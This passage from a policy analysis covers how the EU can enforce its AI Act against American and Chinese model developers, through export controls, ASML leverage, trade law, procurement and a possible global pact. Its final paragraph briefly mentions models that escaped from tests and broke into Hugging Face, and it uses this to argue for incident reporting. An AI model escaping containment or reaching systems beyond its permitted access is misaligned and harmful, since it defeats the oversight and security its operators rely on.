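or about a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from July 2025, comes out slightly lower. Two of the best open models in the world at their release therefore escaped the presumption. Unless the Commission designates such a model, its developer owes Europe little more than a copyright policy and a summary of training data. Newer Chinese models may well be over the line, but developers don't always publish enough to tell.

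A European company can download one of these models and run it on its own machines, where neither Washington nor Beijing can switch it off. That is a large part of the appeal after June. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that the developer loses control too and, for example, can't monitor the model for incidents.

American export controls face the same problem. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open models have so far escaped these controls because nobody can contain a file after its release. The German Marshall Fund adds that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. If a government cuts Europeans off from an American model, some of them may therefore switch to a Chinese one, whose developer has made no commitments to the EU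 or the US government.

The Chinese government could decide to block the release of China's best models abroad. Its list of restricted technology exports has covered some recommendation algorithms since 2020. A ban on new releases would leave previously released models on European servers.

Most Chinese labs have few assets in Europe that a court could seize. Alibaba is an exception, since it runs data centres in Germany as well as its shopping site.

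### What Europe could withhold

Europe's best-known source of leverage is ASML, the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print the most advanced chips, including the ones that train frontier models. If ASML stopped selling these machines, American labs would eventually run short of new computing power.

Restricting ASML's exports would be close to useless as a way to enforce the AI Act. The Dutch government, not the AI Office, decides on ASML's export licences. The machines go to chipmakers such as TSMC in Taiwan, not to OpenAI, and those already installed would keep making chips as long as they got spare parts. They also contain American components, including a light source developed in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate against ASML. The Dutch restricted sales to China largely because the United States asked them to.

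ASML strengthens Europe's position in negotiations with the United States. The German Marshall Fund argues that export controls on frontier AI cannot work without the countries that hold other parts of the supply chain, naming Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If the United States wants their help in keeping chips from China, these countries can ask in return for reliable access to American models, or for a promise to let European evaluators test those models.

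The EU also has a law for answering economic threats, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since the end of 2023. If a foreign government uses trade measures to interfere with the EU's decisions, the EU can respond with tariffs, limits on services or exclusion from public contracts. A threat of tariffs over a fine on OpenAI seems like the kind of case the law was written for. But the Commission may take four months to examine a case, and the member states then normally have eight weeks to vote, which would give Germany's car exporters plenty of time to lobby.

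Public purchasing is even slower, but it carries less political risk. Germany's domestic intelligence service and its French counterpart have replaced the American data company Palantir with a European supplier, according to the German Marshall Fund. The Commission's cloud proposal is more modest. Nolan reports that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control, and the rest would stay open to everyone. Public bodies could also ask that any model they buy come from a provider that follows the Code, which would put pressure on Meta and xAI without a fine or a ban.

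The EU has also led an American company to cut off a customer outside Europe, more or less by accident. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company with Russian ties, because of new EU sanctions. It restored them a few days later. An article in Lawfare observes that the EU had used the same power it complains about. Microsoft acted because it has a large business in Europe that it wants to keep, as do the leading American labs.

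### American rules that help Brussels

Some home-country rules lead companies to do part of what the Act requires, although sceptics usually treat such rules as a threat to it. To get its models back, Anthropic promised to give the US government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release. It also promised to report serious misuse and to supply staff and computing power for the tests. A company that has done this has much of the material for its European model report, and any flaw it fixes for the US government is also fixed for users in Europe. State laws in California, New York and Illinois have a similar effect.

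But the American government learns the results first, and the EU may never see them. The federal framework became final in August without being published. The Center for American Progress describes it as licensing that is voluntary in name only. In October it was still unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*. If it does, the US government could be making models safer for Europeans while preventing the AI Office from checking those models.

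The United States can also drop these demands as suddenly as it made them. Within about a month, the Trump administration delayed an order on voluntary testing because it might slow American companies, issued a weaker one, and then pulled two models off the market. European law changes slowly, which is often a nuisance but gives developers more stable rules when they plan next year's models.

### The push for a global agreement

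The midterm elections in November 2026 gave the Commission some hope of settling these conflicts by treaty. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, helped by voters' worries about AI and data centres. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU is renewing its push for a global AI pact after failing to persuade Trump. Ursula von der Leyen sees the new Congress as an opportunity for talks on global rules, but expects this to take a while.

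It may take longer than that suggests. The new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027, and Trump remains president for two years after that. The president negotiates treaties, and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds majority. In 2025 the White House told the United Nations that it rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. Congress can pass laws that make an agreement easier, for example by creating a proper licensing process that accommodates allies. It could equally pass the bill on remote access, which would give the next order like June's a much stronger legal basis.

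The German Marshall Fund reports that at the G7 summit in France in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for a US-led international coalition to set binding safety rules for frontier AI. They also wanted structured access to advanced models, which would address Europe's main complaint about the cut-off. Common rules would benefit the companies by sparing them conflicting orders from two governments and binding their competitors too.

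The coalition they described would keep chips from adversaries, which presumably means China. Virkkunen is working through the G7 and the G20, but also through the UN, where China has a seat. A pact among allies would be easier to reach and could settle who may test an American model and when, but it would leave out the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open weights. A safeguard that every American lab accepts does little against an attacker who has downloaded a Chinese model.

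Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the groups behind November's open letter want EU leaders to support it. The board could start small, for example with a common form for reporting that a model has escaped from a test. The models that broke into Hugging Face crossed several borders, and Virkkunen expects more such incidents.
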